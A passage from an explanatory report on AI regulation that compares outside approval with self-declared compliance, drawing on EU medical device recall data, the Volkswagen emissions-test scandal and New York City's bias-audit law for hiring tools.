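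The software company could still reuse most of its work. It could include its test of 400 qualified applicants with two-column CVs in the EU technical file, use it to support the documents it keeps in Korea, and report the result to employers in Colorado as a known limitation. The EU requires it to keep the file for ten years, compared with five in Korea and three in Colorado, so the simplest policy is to keep everything for ten years.

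### Which arrangement works better?

No study has compared AI systems approved by an outside body with similar systems whose makers declared them compliant. The EU's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet, and South Korea has barely begun to enforce its law. The available evidence comes from other products or from a single city.

The closest evidence on approval before sale concerns medical devices in general. In *Comparison of rates of safety issues and reporting of trial outcomes for medical devices approved in the European Union and United States*, Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) followed 309 devices that the EU approved from 2005 to 2010, when the FDA often demanded clinical evidence of effectiveness where European bodies asked for less. Of the devices that reached the EU market first, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of the others. After adjustment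 for other differences, the rate was about 2.9 times as high for devices that reached the EU market first.

That supports demanding more evidence before sale, but it is weak evidence about self-declaration, because an outside body checked the riskier devices in both Europe and the United States. The devices that went to Europe first may also have been more experimental in ways the adjustment missed. Patients in Europe got some useful devices earlier, which a count of recalls doesn't measure, and the EU has since tightened its device rules. The FDA's record on AI suggests that an approval body improves the evidence only as far as it requires better evidence, since most cleared AI devices still have no public prospective study.

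Manufacturers can design products to perform well on a fixed test without performing as well in normal use. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected an official emissions test and switched the pollution controls fully on. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. The old tests could mislead even without such software, since manufacturers could legally tune cars to a known driving cycle. Letting providers choose their own tests avoids this problem, but they can then choose easy ones. Letting an inspector vary the details of a published scenario, as the UN driving rules do, seems better than either approach.

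New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated tools to screen applicants to get an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. The main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool shortlisted 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women would be 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio. It also doesn't require auditors to test accuracy, so a tool that picked applicants at random would score well, with ratios near 1.

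In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The rest weren't necessarily breaking New York City's law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs does. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Applicants had few audit reports to read, partly because hardly anyone was checking whether employers had published them.
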